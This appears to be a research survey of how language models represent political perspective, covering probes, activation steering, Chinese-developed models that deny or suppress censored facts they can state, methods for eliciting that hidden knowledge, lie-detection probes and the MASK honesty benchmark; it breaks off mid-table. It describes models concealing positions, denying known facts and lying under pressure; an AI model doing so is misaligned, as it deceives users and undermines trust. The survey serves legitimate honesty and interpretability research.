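Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative a politician is. They prompted Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write a statement by each of 552 American lawmakers. The probes predicted each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They trained a separate probe on each of a model's attention heads, which carry information between words; Llama 2 has 1,024.

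In each model, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores of lawmakers the probes had not seen. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the correlation was about 0.15. Non-linear probes did little or no better.

Much of that 0.85 could come from recognising the party. If two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap, a probe that sorts everyone by party and orders them at random within each party reaches 0.75. By the same rough calculation, 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The probes could therefore tell a moderate Democrat from a progressive one, but only with modest accuracy.

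The probes learned something more general than voting scores. Without retraining, their predictions of the slant of 400 news outlets correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by the company Ad Fontes Media. They also tracked shifts within a single text. When Mistral wrote an essay covering both sides of immigration, one probe's reading moved left on the passage about benefits and right on the passage about problems. A model's own position is unlikely to change between paragraphs, so the probe was probably measuring the perspective the model was writing from at that moment.

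Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used what politicians write instead of how they vote. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained as an assistant, and trained a probe at each layer to identify the author's party. Probes at the first layers did little better than chance, but from layer 14 the AUC was above 0.92. At layer 18, which she chose for steering, the probe's direction separated the two parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. A simpler direction, from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one, reached only 0.715.

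When Tam asked the same model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. She infers that the model encodes much more partisan information than it reports. The gap is smaller than the probe's AUC and the model's accuracy suggest, because they are different measures. The two parties' scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart, so the probe could reach about 83% accuracy if both sets of scores were normally distributed. The probe also learned from labelled tweets, while the model had to guess without labelled examples.

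The probe may also owe some of its success to the words themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without a floor, the score that a simple classifier reaches from the text alone. He then calculates how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to the truth probes from *The Geometry of Truth*. On statements comparing the size of two numbers, the text classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from a probe trained and tested on them. But when both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the classifier scored 0.49 and the probe scored 0.97. The maximum score is 1, so the probe closed (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the classifier and a perfect score. Congressional tweets are full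 of party slogans, so a text classifier would probably score high on them. Tam compared her probe with the model's guess, which doesn't measure how well a text classifier would do.

### Steering the perspective

Kim and colleagues tested whether their directions affect what a model writes. They pushed the activations of their three models left or right by different amounts and had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine policy issues. GPT-4o rated each essay's slant; its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. Pushing right made the essays more conservative, and the correlation between push and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion and weakest on free speech and trust in science.

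Tam steered Llama 3.1 on 150 prompts. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system. When steered right, it produced a quotation, attributed to a real Republican congressman, that called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and predicted a 20–30% tax increase. Tam could not trace the quotation. Asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Steering barely changed its advice on buying a car.

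The steering was imperfect. Steering the model to the right on repealing Obamacare produced a list of medical charities that oppose repeal. Removing the direction produced a neutral biography of Bernie Sanders but a conservative argument against Medicare for All. Tam gives examples of these patterns but doesn't report how often each occurred, so the reliability of the steering is hard to judge.

A single left–right axis is probably too simple. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that directions fitted to DW-NOMINATE scores carried over well to detecting political bias in texts but less well to simulating how people vote. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn that one axis can mix up separate political concepts and use several dimensions instead.

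Tam interprets her direction as part of the model's representation of its user, which the model then reflects back. Her experiments don't test this. The labels describe people who wrote tweets, and none of the steering prompts described a user. Like Kim and colleagues, she measured the politics of a text. To support her interpretation, a study would have to show that a conservative user shifts the model's activations along this direction even when the text it is reading is neutral or progressive.

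### Whether neutrality is only on the surface

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) asks what post-training did to the partisan direction. She gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and to its base version, which had only been pretrained. Some were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others concerned history, science or how to cook a steak. She then scored both models' layer 18 activations along the direction from the tweets.

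| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Range of scores | Standard deviation | Typical text on political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.50 to 1.25 | 0.24 | Takes one side, which varies with the prompt |
| Instruct | −0.01 to 0.39 | 0.07 | Describes the issue or lists arguments for both sides |

Tam concludes that the assistant's neutrality is "functional, not structural". On this view, post-training narrowed the partisan signal and cut its connection to the output, but left the underlying structure intact.

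The scores are weak evidence for this because the probe learned its direction from the Instruct model only, and post-training may have changed what that direction encodes. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan. So the wider range of scores in the base model can't show that it had a wide partisan signal, or that training compressed one.

Even in the Instruct model, the scores don't measure stance. They averaged 0.169 when the model gave balanced answers, higher than the 0.080 average for Republican tweets. Tam attributes most of the 0.169 to a constant inherited from the tweets, and much of the rest to a component that responds to formal text with numbered points. If the direction is sensitive to format, the Instruct model's scores might cluster simply because it is about to write the same kind of structured answer nearly every time.

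Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Five of these features corresponded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration. They were active on a few of the 84 short prompts in the base model and on none in the Instruct model. Post-training had not disabled them, though, since in her earlier paper the same features responded to partisan tweets in the Instruct model.

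Tam's steering experiment gives better support. She added individual features to both models' activations on 12 prompts. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" under one feature and a "moral imperative" under another, while the Instruct model gave a balanced description both times. Post-training evidently made the output less sensitive to these features. Tam's description of the causal pathway as severed is too strong, because steering along the whole partisan direction did change the Instruct model's answers in her earlier experiments.

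The more modest finding that remains is that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, can distinguish Republican from Democratic text and still write balanced answers. This is hardly evidence of a hidden bias, since a neutral political scientist could also sort the tweets, and a model needs the same information to answer attributed-belief prompts about the parties. To test the structural claim, a researcher would have to train a probe on each version with the same tweets, then measure how well each probe works on the other version.

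Applying a fixed direction is risky even within one version of a model. Kozlowski and colleagues built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's representations of common words. With no system prompt, words' positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.02). With a one-sentence liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (r = 0.75), and with a conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (r = 0.79). Steering the model along a political direction might therefore also make it more or less approving, depending on its persona.

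### The politics attributed to the user

The simplest way to find out what politics a model attributes to a user is to ask it. In Timoneda's audit, the scripted users ended their political conversations by asking the system to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. The rating is the system's description of the user, which may not be what affected its earlier answers.

Probes could in principle detect the attribution directly, but existing probes for other user traits show how easily the results can mislead. Garg re-examined probes meant to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations. They were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate, because the conversations had been role-played to reveal those traits. The probes' scores therefore don't show whether the model represents the user. A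 probe trained on users who announce that they are Republicans would have the same problem.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied a different attribute, what the user wants from the conversation. They had models rate how much a user was seeking things like validation, information or emotional support, then trained probes on those ratings. Steering along the probes' directions reduced social sycophancy, their term for excessive affirmation of the user, but the direction for users who want objectivity had the opposite of the effect they expected. A political version of this experiment would need conversations in which the user's politics differ from the text's, as with the pasted speech.

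### Finding the side a model takes

None of these studies first established which side the model itself takes. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, did so and then measured how far that side affected the model's advice. They used 220 contested questions with no correct answer, each with two opposing positions. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Six models answered every question in four framings, always in a fresh conversation:

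- Forced choice: the model had to come down on one side. Pradhan and colleagues took its answers, sampled six times, as its own position.
- Advocacy: the user asked for the strongest argument for a given position.
- Hypothetical: the user had been asked the question, leaned toward one position and wanted help thinking it through.
- Advice: the user faced the decision personally and leaned toward one position.

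Two further models, which agreed closely with each other (r = 0.98), scored each answer from −4 to +4. A positive score meant that the answer supported the side the model had picked in the forced choice. Let s₁ be the score when the user asks for or leans toward that side, and s₂ the score when the user asks for or leans toward the other. The own influence m and the ask influence d are then

m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2 and d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2.

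Suppose a model picks the carbon tax in the forced choice. Its answer scores +3 when the user leans toward the tax and −1 when the user leans against it. Then m = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and d = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The model partly follows each user, but its answers average one point toward the tax. Pradhan and colleagues call it compliance when a model always argues the user's side as strongly as possible (m = 0, d = 4), and conviction when it always argues its own side that strongly (m = 4, d = 0).

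All six models could argue either side. In the advocacy framing, d averaged 3.87 and m was close to zero. Paired-prompt tests of political bias use much the same framing, so a model can pass them and still favour one side when it gives advice. In the hypothetical framing, the models followed the user less and showed more of their own leaning. In the advice framing, d fell by about another half point and m stayed about the same. The table gives the results for policy questions in the hypothetical framing.

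| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Strength of forced choice (0–4) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly took up the user's position. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, and on some questions it did. For example, all its replies about cancelling student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. On average, though, its answers scored 2.93 (1.52 + 1.41) for users who shared its side and 0.11 (1.52 − 1.41) for users who didn't, so its typical response to a user on the other side was close to neutral.

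The models also showed their own positions least on policy questions. On moral dilemmas, every model favored its own side more than four times as strongly as on policy questions. This may be because developers give so much attention to political bias, for which public tests exist. Pradhan and colleagues found no comparable test for contested moral advice.

### A hidden position or none to hide

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer look almost identical in their advice on policy. Both usually reached no verdict, and their advice changed little from user to user. Muse stated no view of its own in any of 282 policy replies. But when forced to choose, it took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, and Sonnet did so on only 4%. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals strong positions, while Sonnet has only weak ones.

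The contrast is real, but it can be interpreted in other ways. A forced choice measures how strongly a model argues when it has to pick, which may differ from how firmly it holds the position elsewhere. Sonnet's weak answers might come from trained reticence that persists even in a forced choice. Muse's own influence on policy was practically zero, so any positions it withheld weren't tilting its advice on those questions.

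Withholding a position matters more when the position affects the advice. Across all domains, the models one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46% of hypothetical replies when the user disagreed with the model's forced choice, and in 16% when the user agreed with it. Of all these critical replies, 85% never stated a view as the model's own. Sonnet stated one in 42% of its critical replies, far more than any other model, so a model can evidently criticise the user's position and disclose its own in the same reply.

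The 85% does not measure the share of users left unaware that the model disagrees. Grok disclosed a view in only 1% of its critical replies by this measure, yet "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" makes its disagreement obvious without presenting the verdict as an opinion. The classifiers found a stated view in 99% of advocacy replies, which Pradhan and colleagues take as a sign that they detect disclosure reliably. But the advocacy prompt told the models to write in the first person as someone who holds the view, so the result shows that the classifiers recognise first-person opinions and is weak evidence that they detect subtler forms of disclosure.

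### Reading the position from activations

Pradhan and colleagues could examine activations only in the three open-weight models, Ministral, Muse and Qwen. They labelled each prompt by whether its position matched the model's forced choice, and trained probes to predict that label from activations before the model began to reply. The probes therefore detect agreement with the position in the prompt rather than a left or right leaning.

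Of the models tested, Ministral followed users most closely on policy, and its replies barely showed its own side. A probe on its middle layers still identified whether the user's position matched Ministral's own, with an accuracy of 0.88 against a baseline of 0.53.

Results from other domains make it unlikely that the probe was detecting the politics of the text. With policy questions alone, it might have been, because "matches the model's position" and "is a progressive position" would be nearly the same label if Ministral usually picked the progressive side. But probes trained on four domains also worked on the fifth, and a probe can't learn the difference between left and right from questions about etiquette and software. Probes trained in one framing also worked in the others.

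It is harder to rule out that the probe detects which position sounds more sensible or is more popular, since either could influence the forced choice in every domain. A text-only baseline of the kind Garg recommends would help. Questions on which two models pick opposite sides would also help, because if each probe detects its own model's position, the two probes should give opposite answers to the same text.

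### What happens when researchers push on the position

Pradhan and colleagues tested whether the signal affects the advice by pushing each model's activations against its own side at two layers, along the line between average disagreement and average agreement. The full push was three times the natural gap between agreeing and disagreeing activations. It moved Qwen's hypothetical replies from +1.29, on its own side, to −1.76, on the other. Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse's shifted less. Half the push produced results in between.

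They then pushed only when the user disagreed with the model. On the moral questions, Qwen and Ministral followed the user more closely, and Muse barely changed. In advocacy, all three models still argued the requested side at close to full strength under the same push. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that in every framing the models compute whether they agree, but that the result affects the reply only in some framings.

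A large enough disturbance can alter any answer, so the researchers also tried a random push of the same size. It changed almost nothing, apart from a small shift the opposite way in Qwen. When they deleted the direction instead of pushing along it, the advice stayed the same. They suggest that the model stores the signal in several places, so removing one copy makes no difference. But the result would also fit a model that doesn't normally rely on this direction and responds only to pushes well beyond its usual range.

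Pradhan and colleagues list further limits. They define a model's position as its behaviour in the forced choice and don't call it a belief. The probe may partly track a general assistant persona. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at the full push, so they excluded those and regard the half push, which preserved 96% of replies, as better evidence. There are no human-labelled answers for checking the judges of stance and disclosure. Each framing used one English template, the conversations had no later turns, and the user always stated a leaning, so the results may not hold for someone who asks a question without stating one.

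### Readable, steerable and true

Like a truth probe, a political probe can read information that the model never uses, because its training rewards it for finding whatever predicts the label. Steering adds evidence that a direction can influence the output, but it doesn't establish what the direction means. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a small push v, the change in the output is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each activation. If another vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

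J(v + v₀) = Jv.

Infinitely many directions can therefore produce the same behaviour, so successfully steering the model along one of them doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction.

Steering can also affect more than the researcher intended. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama 3 8B by steering its activations from agreement toward disagreement. On topics where the model had agreed with users on both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%, even though the model represented the two kinds of agreement in largely separate parts of its activation space.

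Pradhan and colleagues' direction also separates agreement from disagreement. Steering along it may have changed how readily the model endorses whatever position the user offers, without changing the model's own position on student debt or whistleblowing. That would also explain why advocacy didn't change, since a model can write an argument on request without agreeing with anyone. One could test this by steering the model and then asking a related question in which the user offers no position.

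Political steering also works on standard questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used it to shift models' answers to that test in several languages. A model's stance can evidently change without any new information about the world.

None of these probes tests a model's knowledge of political facts. Pradhan and colleagues deliberately chose questions without correct answers. Tam's labels record the party of a tweet's author, so a true claim and a false one by the same Republican get the same label. When Tam steered the model to the right, its output cited a tax increase of 20–30%, but neither the probe nor the steering could show whether the model had accurate information about the cost of Medicare for All.

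Applying the agreement probe to politicized facts wouldn't close this gap by itself. If a developer had trained a model to deny that human activity is the main cause of global warming, the model would pick the denial in a forced choice. The researcher would then label the denial as the model's own position, and a probe trained on that label could predict it perfectly even if the model still held the correct information.

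## Models trained to withhold or deny political facts

Some commercial models deny political facts that they can also state correctly. The best-known examples are open-weight models from Chinese companies. When a user asks how government policy in Xinjiang has affected Uyghur traditions, a model from the Qwen3 family usually answers that the government protects and promotes those traditions. Occasionally it answers the same question by accurately describing the restrictions on Uyghurs, which it would be unlikely to do by chance if it had never learned about them.

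These models are a natural test case because the gap between the information they hold and the answers they give formed during ordinary commercial training. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in their models, and a planted habit may be easier to detect. Chinese rules require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and the effect seems to go well beyond one company. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and were less accurate, and these differences were smaller on less sensitive questions.

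Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't establish regulation as the cause. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models have the accurate information. If a model learned the official account from state media during pretraining and nothing contradicted it, its wrong answers would reflect a biased belief rather than trained suppression. Telling the two apart requires getting the accurate information out of the model.

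### Drawing out accurate answers

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried to do this with two models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet, Covid-19 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them.

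To build the answer key, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini and split them into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three answers and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct, which left over 1,500 reference facts. The Qwen models then answered each question ten times. Gemini gave each answer what the researchers call an honesty score, from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness. It also marked each reference fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted.

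One method was to train the models further on examples of general honesty, such as admitting to an earlier deception. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so the training couldn't have taught the models the missing facts.

| Model | Honesty score | Reference facts mentioned | Answers contradicting a reference fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untreated | 42.8 | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B, honesty training | 52.0 | 55% | 33% |
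| Qwen3-VL-8B, untreated | 17.2 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty training | 40.2 | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 94.0 | 82% | 4% |

The effect on the smaller model is strong evidence of hidden information. Casademunt and colleagues also pooled the ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the model's answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. By that measure, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% afterwards.

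The training reduced refusals much more than false statements. The smaller model's refusals fell from 18% of answers to 1%, and it mentioned nearly four times as many facts, but more than a third of its answers still contradicted at least one fact.

Other methods included instructions to be honest, steering, and changes to the format or the earlier part of the conversation. The best of them raised Qwen3-32B's honesty score to 66.1. Two also worked on much larger models, and one raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15.3 to 82.6. No method removed all false answers from any model. In DeepSeek-R1, the share of answers with a contradiction fell from 38% to about 6%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 4%.

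The reason these methods work is less clear. Further training on ordinary chat examples also made Qwen3's answers more truthful, as did filling the conversation with unrelated exchanges. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods weaken the habit of hiding information without encouraging honesty as such. One of the most effective methods had the model speak as an unbiased character. Its success shows that the model has the information, but not that the model treats it as true, since a model can also voice a character whose views are wrong. The honesty training is better evidence on this point because it did not specify which account of Tiananmen the model should give.

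### Asking a model to check its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. They showed each model one of its answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. They also asked the model directly whether its last reply was inaccurate or biased. The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers it catches and the share of truthful answers it lets through. Guessing would score 50%.

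| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges the answer as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model judges the answer as its own | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe trained on other material | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |

A model can evidently give a false answer and then classify it as false, but the result depends heavily on how the request is worded. When asked about its own reply, the smaller model reported errors in 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its untruthful ones. As with Kahan's respondents, the model gave the information more reliably when the question didn't ask it to speak for itself.

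The task was easier than ordinary fact-checking because the researchers left out answers on which their measures of truthfulness conflicted. Style may also have helped. If the false answers tended to praise the government in general terms, a model could flag them by their tone without checking any facts. Rewriting the true and false answers in the same neutral style would test this.

The probe results are harder to interpret. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of identical replies, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. The label therefore recorded the instruction, not whether the reply was false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often such a label matches actual lying. If a model lies in a share d₀ of cases when told to be honest and d₁ when told to deceive, and both instructions are equally common, the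 labels agree at the rate

½[(1 − d₀) + d₁].

If the replies are identical, d₀ and d₁ are equal and the rate is exactly one half, the same as chance. The probes still flagged many censored answers, but they may have been detecting something other than falsehood. On a standard set of questions about popular misconceptions, their AUC was only 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one. The larger model's probe also flagged 43% of its truthful answers about China.

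In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with the same 90 questions. They trained four kinds of probe, some non-linear, on 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the model's reply contradicted something established earlier. They tested the probes on five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, another Chinese model. After each answer, they added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The AUC was at least 0.98 for every model with 9 billion or more parameters, and between 0.61 and 0.80 for the one with 2 billion.

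Those figures cover only the clearest cases. A judge model rated how deceptive each answer was, and Hollinsworth and colleagues discarded the 81% to 92% of answers that it rated neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive. The truthful answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 questions, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the less sensitive subjects. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would rule this out.

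Clearly deceptive answers were also rarer in larger Qwen3.5 models, falling from 10.7% in the smallest to 3.7% in the largest. Kimi K3, which is even larger, gave them 10.4% of the time, so size alone doesn't prevent them.

### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives researchers another place to look for withheld information. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. In February and March 2025, they asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. For 12 topics (1.9%), they got an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned at least one keyword from the topic, but the final answer mentioned none. Many of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls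 for collective action.

This is suggestive, but keywords are a crude measure of information. Reasoning that only restates the question contains its keywords even if the model has no information about the subject, and an answer that discusses the subject in other words would count as suppression. At least four of the errors came from DeepSeek's online service blocking the prompts, so they are not evidence of how the model itself was trained.

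The comparison group is also small. Qiu and colleagues found no suppression on 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the 2021 Suez Canal blockage. But even if suppression were as common on these topics as on the sensitive ones (11%), the study would have about a one in ten chance of finding no cases among 20 (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10).

The researchers estimated what DeepSeek-R1 would have said without suppression by having DeepSeek-V3 write answers from R1's reasoning. Words such as "oversight", "media" and "data" appeared less often in R1's original answers than in the reconstructed ones. However, DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same developer and may also withhold information.

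Suppression may also affect the reasoning. On historical topics, about a quarter of the original answers dropped every keyword, yet the original and reconstructed answers were very similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may already have moved away from the subject. A researcher who treats the written reasoning as a full record of what the model knows would miss such cases.

### What the question set and answer key can support

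Casademunt and colleagues deliberately chose questions about China that Qwen3 answered badly, so the untreated honesty scores don't measure how accurately it usually answers questions on the subject. The comparison between treated and untreated models is fair, since both answered the same questions afresh. But choosing for low accuracy picks out both questions the model can't answer and questions it won't answer truthfully. One question asks why an incident at a Hong Kong metro station in August 2019 became a focus for rumours, and a model might know little about it.

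Across ten answers with the best method, Qwen3-32B stated about 86% of the reference facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. Ignorance could explain at most the remaining 14%, which could also reflect suppression or a mix of the two. Asking equally obscure questions about a country that Chinese censors have no interest in would help to separate the two.

The answer key is also weak because it relies on American models. One supplied the claims, another extracted them, and a third checked them and graded the answers, so an error or slant common to these models would count as truth. Many of the facts are easy to verify elsewhere, such as the Chinese government's detention of the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008 over Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. Others contain interpretation, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into the metro incident deepened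 public suspicion. A better key would use documents instead of model answers and include facts that embarrass Western governments as well as the Chinese one.

These caveats don't seriously weaken the conclusion that these models hold information they often deny. Honesty training, the models' judgements of their own answers and several other methods all support it, and each method has different weaknesses. The exact percentages are less certain.

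### Refusals, omissions and false statements

A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen leaves users aware that they are missing information. A model can also describe the square's architecture and leave out the killings, or falsely say that nobody died. The honesty score does not fully separate these cases, because the grading instructions give under 25 points both to an answer with almost no information and to one that is entirely false. The separate counts of missing and contradicted facts are more useful. Among the methods tried on the smaller Qwen3 model, the one with the fewest contradictions still had them in 15% of answers, and its answers included only 9% of the facts, so it had made the model less informative rather than more honest.

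The question set also has few questions that Qwen3-32B simply refuses to answer. Casademunt and colleagues selected questions using a score that gave a refusal 50 and a false answer close to 0, so questions the model always refused were unlikely to be chosen. The results are therefore better evidence about denial than about refusal.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked four Chinese-developed models for help with lawful political activities, varying only where the activity would take place. The models refused 86% of English requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in foreign democracies. Kimi K2.6, for example, offered a plan for a petition in Canada but not for the same petition in China. Four American models showed a milder pattern, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in other countries.

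Chinese censors have tended to tolerate criticism more than attempts to organise people, but the four Chinese models refused 42% of requests that opposed a government policy without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that always did so labelled 95.2% of the purely critical ones correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that confusion between criticism and organising did not cause the refusals.

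That gap between what a model can recognise and what it does is real, but it doesn't involve political facts. The users wanted help with a task, and a model can refuse to help without denying anything. Liu and colleagues also can't say which stage of training produced the refusals.

### The same question in another language

The language of a prompt can change a model's stance even when the prompt doesn't ask for a censored fact. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) took 60 issues from American and Chinese news, 30 related to each country. They combined these issues with everyday writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or an outline for a report, and gave four models 36,000 prompts each, half in English and half in Chinese. Another model classified the stance of each text. The table shows the share of texts that presented only the positive side of an issue.

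| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

All four models, including the two American ones, wrote more favourably about China in Chinese, so censorship training by Chinese developers can't be the whole explanation. Part of the shift may be a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese, because one-sidedly positive texts about US issues also became more common. That comparison is imperfect, since some issues in the US set are really about China, such as its use of pandas in diplomacy.

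Lim and Röttger suggest that the models learned different viewpoints from English and Chinese texts. A model might also use the language as a clue about the user and adapt its answers to the views it predicts a Chinese reader holds. The study's design can't distinguish these explanations.

Changing the language of a question is also a less clean framing manipulation than changing the asker. The model's weights stay the same, but a fact learned from English text may be harder to recall in Chinese, so a different answer in Chinese could reflect poorer recall rather than withholding. To check this, a researcher could ask about sensitive and harmless facts in both languages. If accuracy in Chinese fell equally for both kinds of fact, poorer recall would be the likelier explanation.

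In the stance study, language made slightly more difference overall than whether a model was American or Chinese, mainly because of the China issues. For refusals, Pan and Xu found that a model's origin mattered more than language. This makes sense if developers train refusals deliberately while much of the slant in longer texts comes from the training data.

Language can also change how a model withholds information. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests made in Chinese, for instance by pointing users to official channels, but only 2% of those made in English. Testing these models in English and counting only refusals would miss most of this behaviour.

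### Slants with no agreed answer

Most political slants are milder than denying a massacre. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how positive the descriptions were. The stances expressed differed between models from different regions and between languages, and American models differed among themselves on progressive values.

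The methods used on the Qwen models depend on an answer key from a source outside the dispute. GPT-4.1 mini could provide one because its developer had no obvious reason to hide what happened at Tiananmen. No model is similarly outside the disputes over progressive values or the carbon tax. If honesty training made a model more favourable to the tax, researchers couldn't tell whether the training had uncovered a hidden view or created a new one.

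The methods carry over to politicized questions with well-established answers. If a model told users that the cause of global warming was unknown, a researcher could train it on unrelated examples of honesty and see whether it then gave the correct answer. The researcher could also have the model check its own reply as if another model had written it.

Selective omission is harder to assess because someone must first decide which facts a fair essay should contain. An essay on the carbon tax might contain only true statements but leave out the cost to poor households or the effect on emissions, and supporters and opponents of the tax would probably list different facts that it should include. Researchers could ask both sides for facts that the other accepts as true, then check which ones the model leaves out and whether it can state them when asked directly. This would show whether the model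 knew the missing facts, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether the essay needed them.

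## What the evidence means for tests of honesty

The Chinese models that denied political facts could often state the same facts correctly. An accuracy test would give them the same low score as models that had never learned the facts, because it compares answers only with the truth. An honesty test compares a model's answers with what the model holds to be true, which has to be measured separately. This is difficult even for a factual question such as the US poverty rate, and more difficult for contested questions.

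### How MASK measures lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built the best-known test of this kind from 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Most examples concern a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In one conversation, a "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, for instance while drafting a press statement. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask the model about the same proposition three times, and for yes/no propositions two more questions check related details. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. A second model then reads the reply given under pressure and extracts the statement it makes, S. With T as the true answer,

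lie: S ≠ B

inaccuracy: B ≠ T.

A model can therefore be wrong without lying, or lie despite knowing a great deal. An example counts as neither honest nor a lie if the model avoids a clear statement or its neutral answers disagree with each other. The table shows results for five of the models. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting the honest answers and the lies.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Accuracy of beliefs |
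|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
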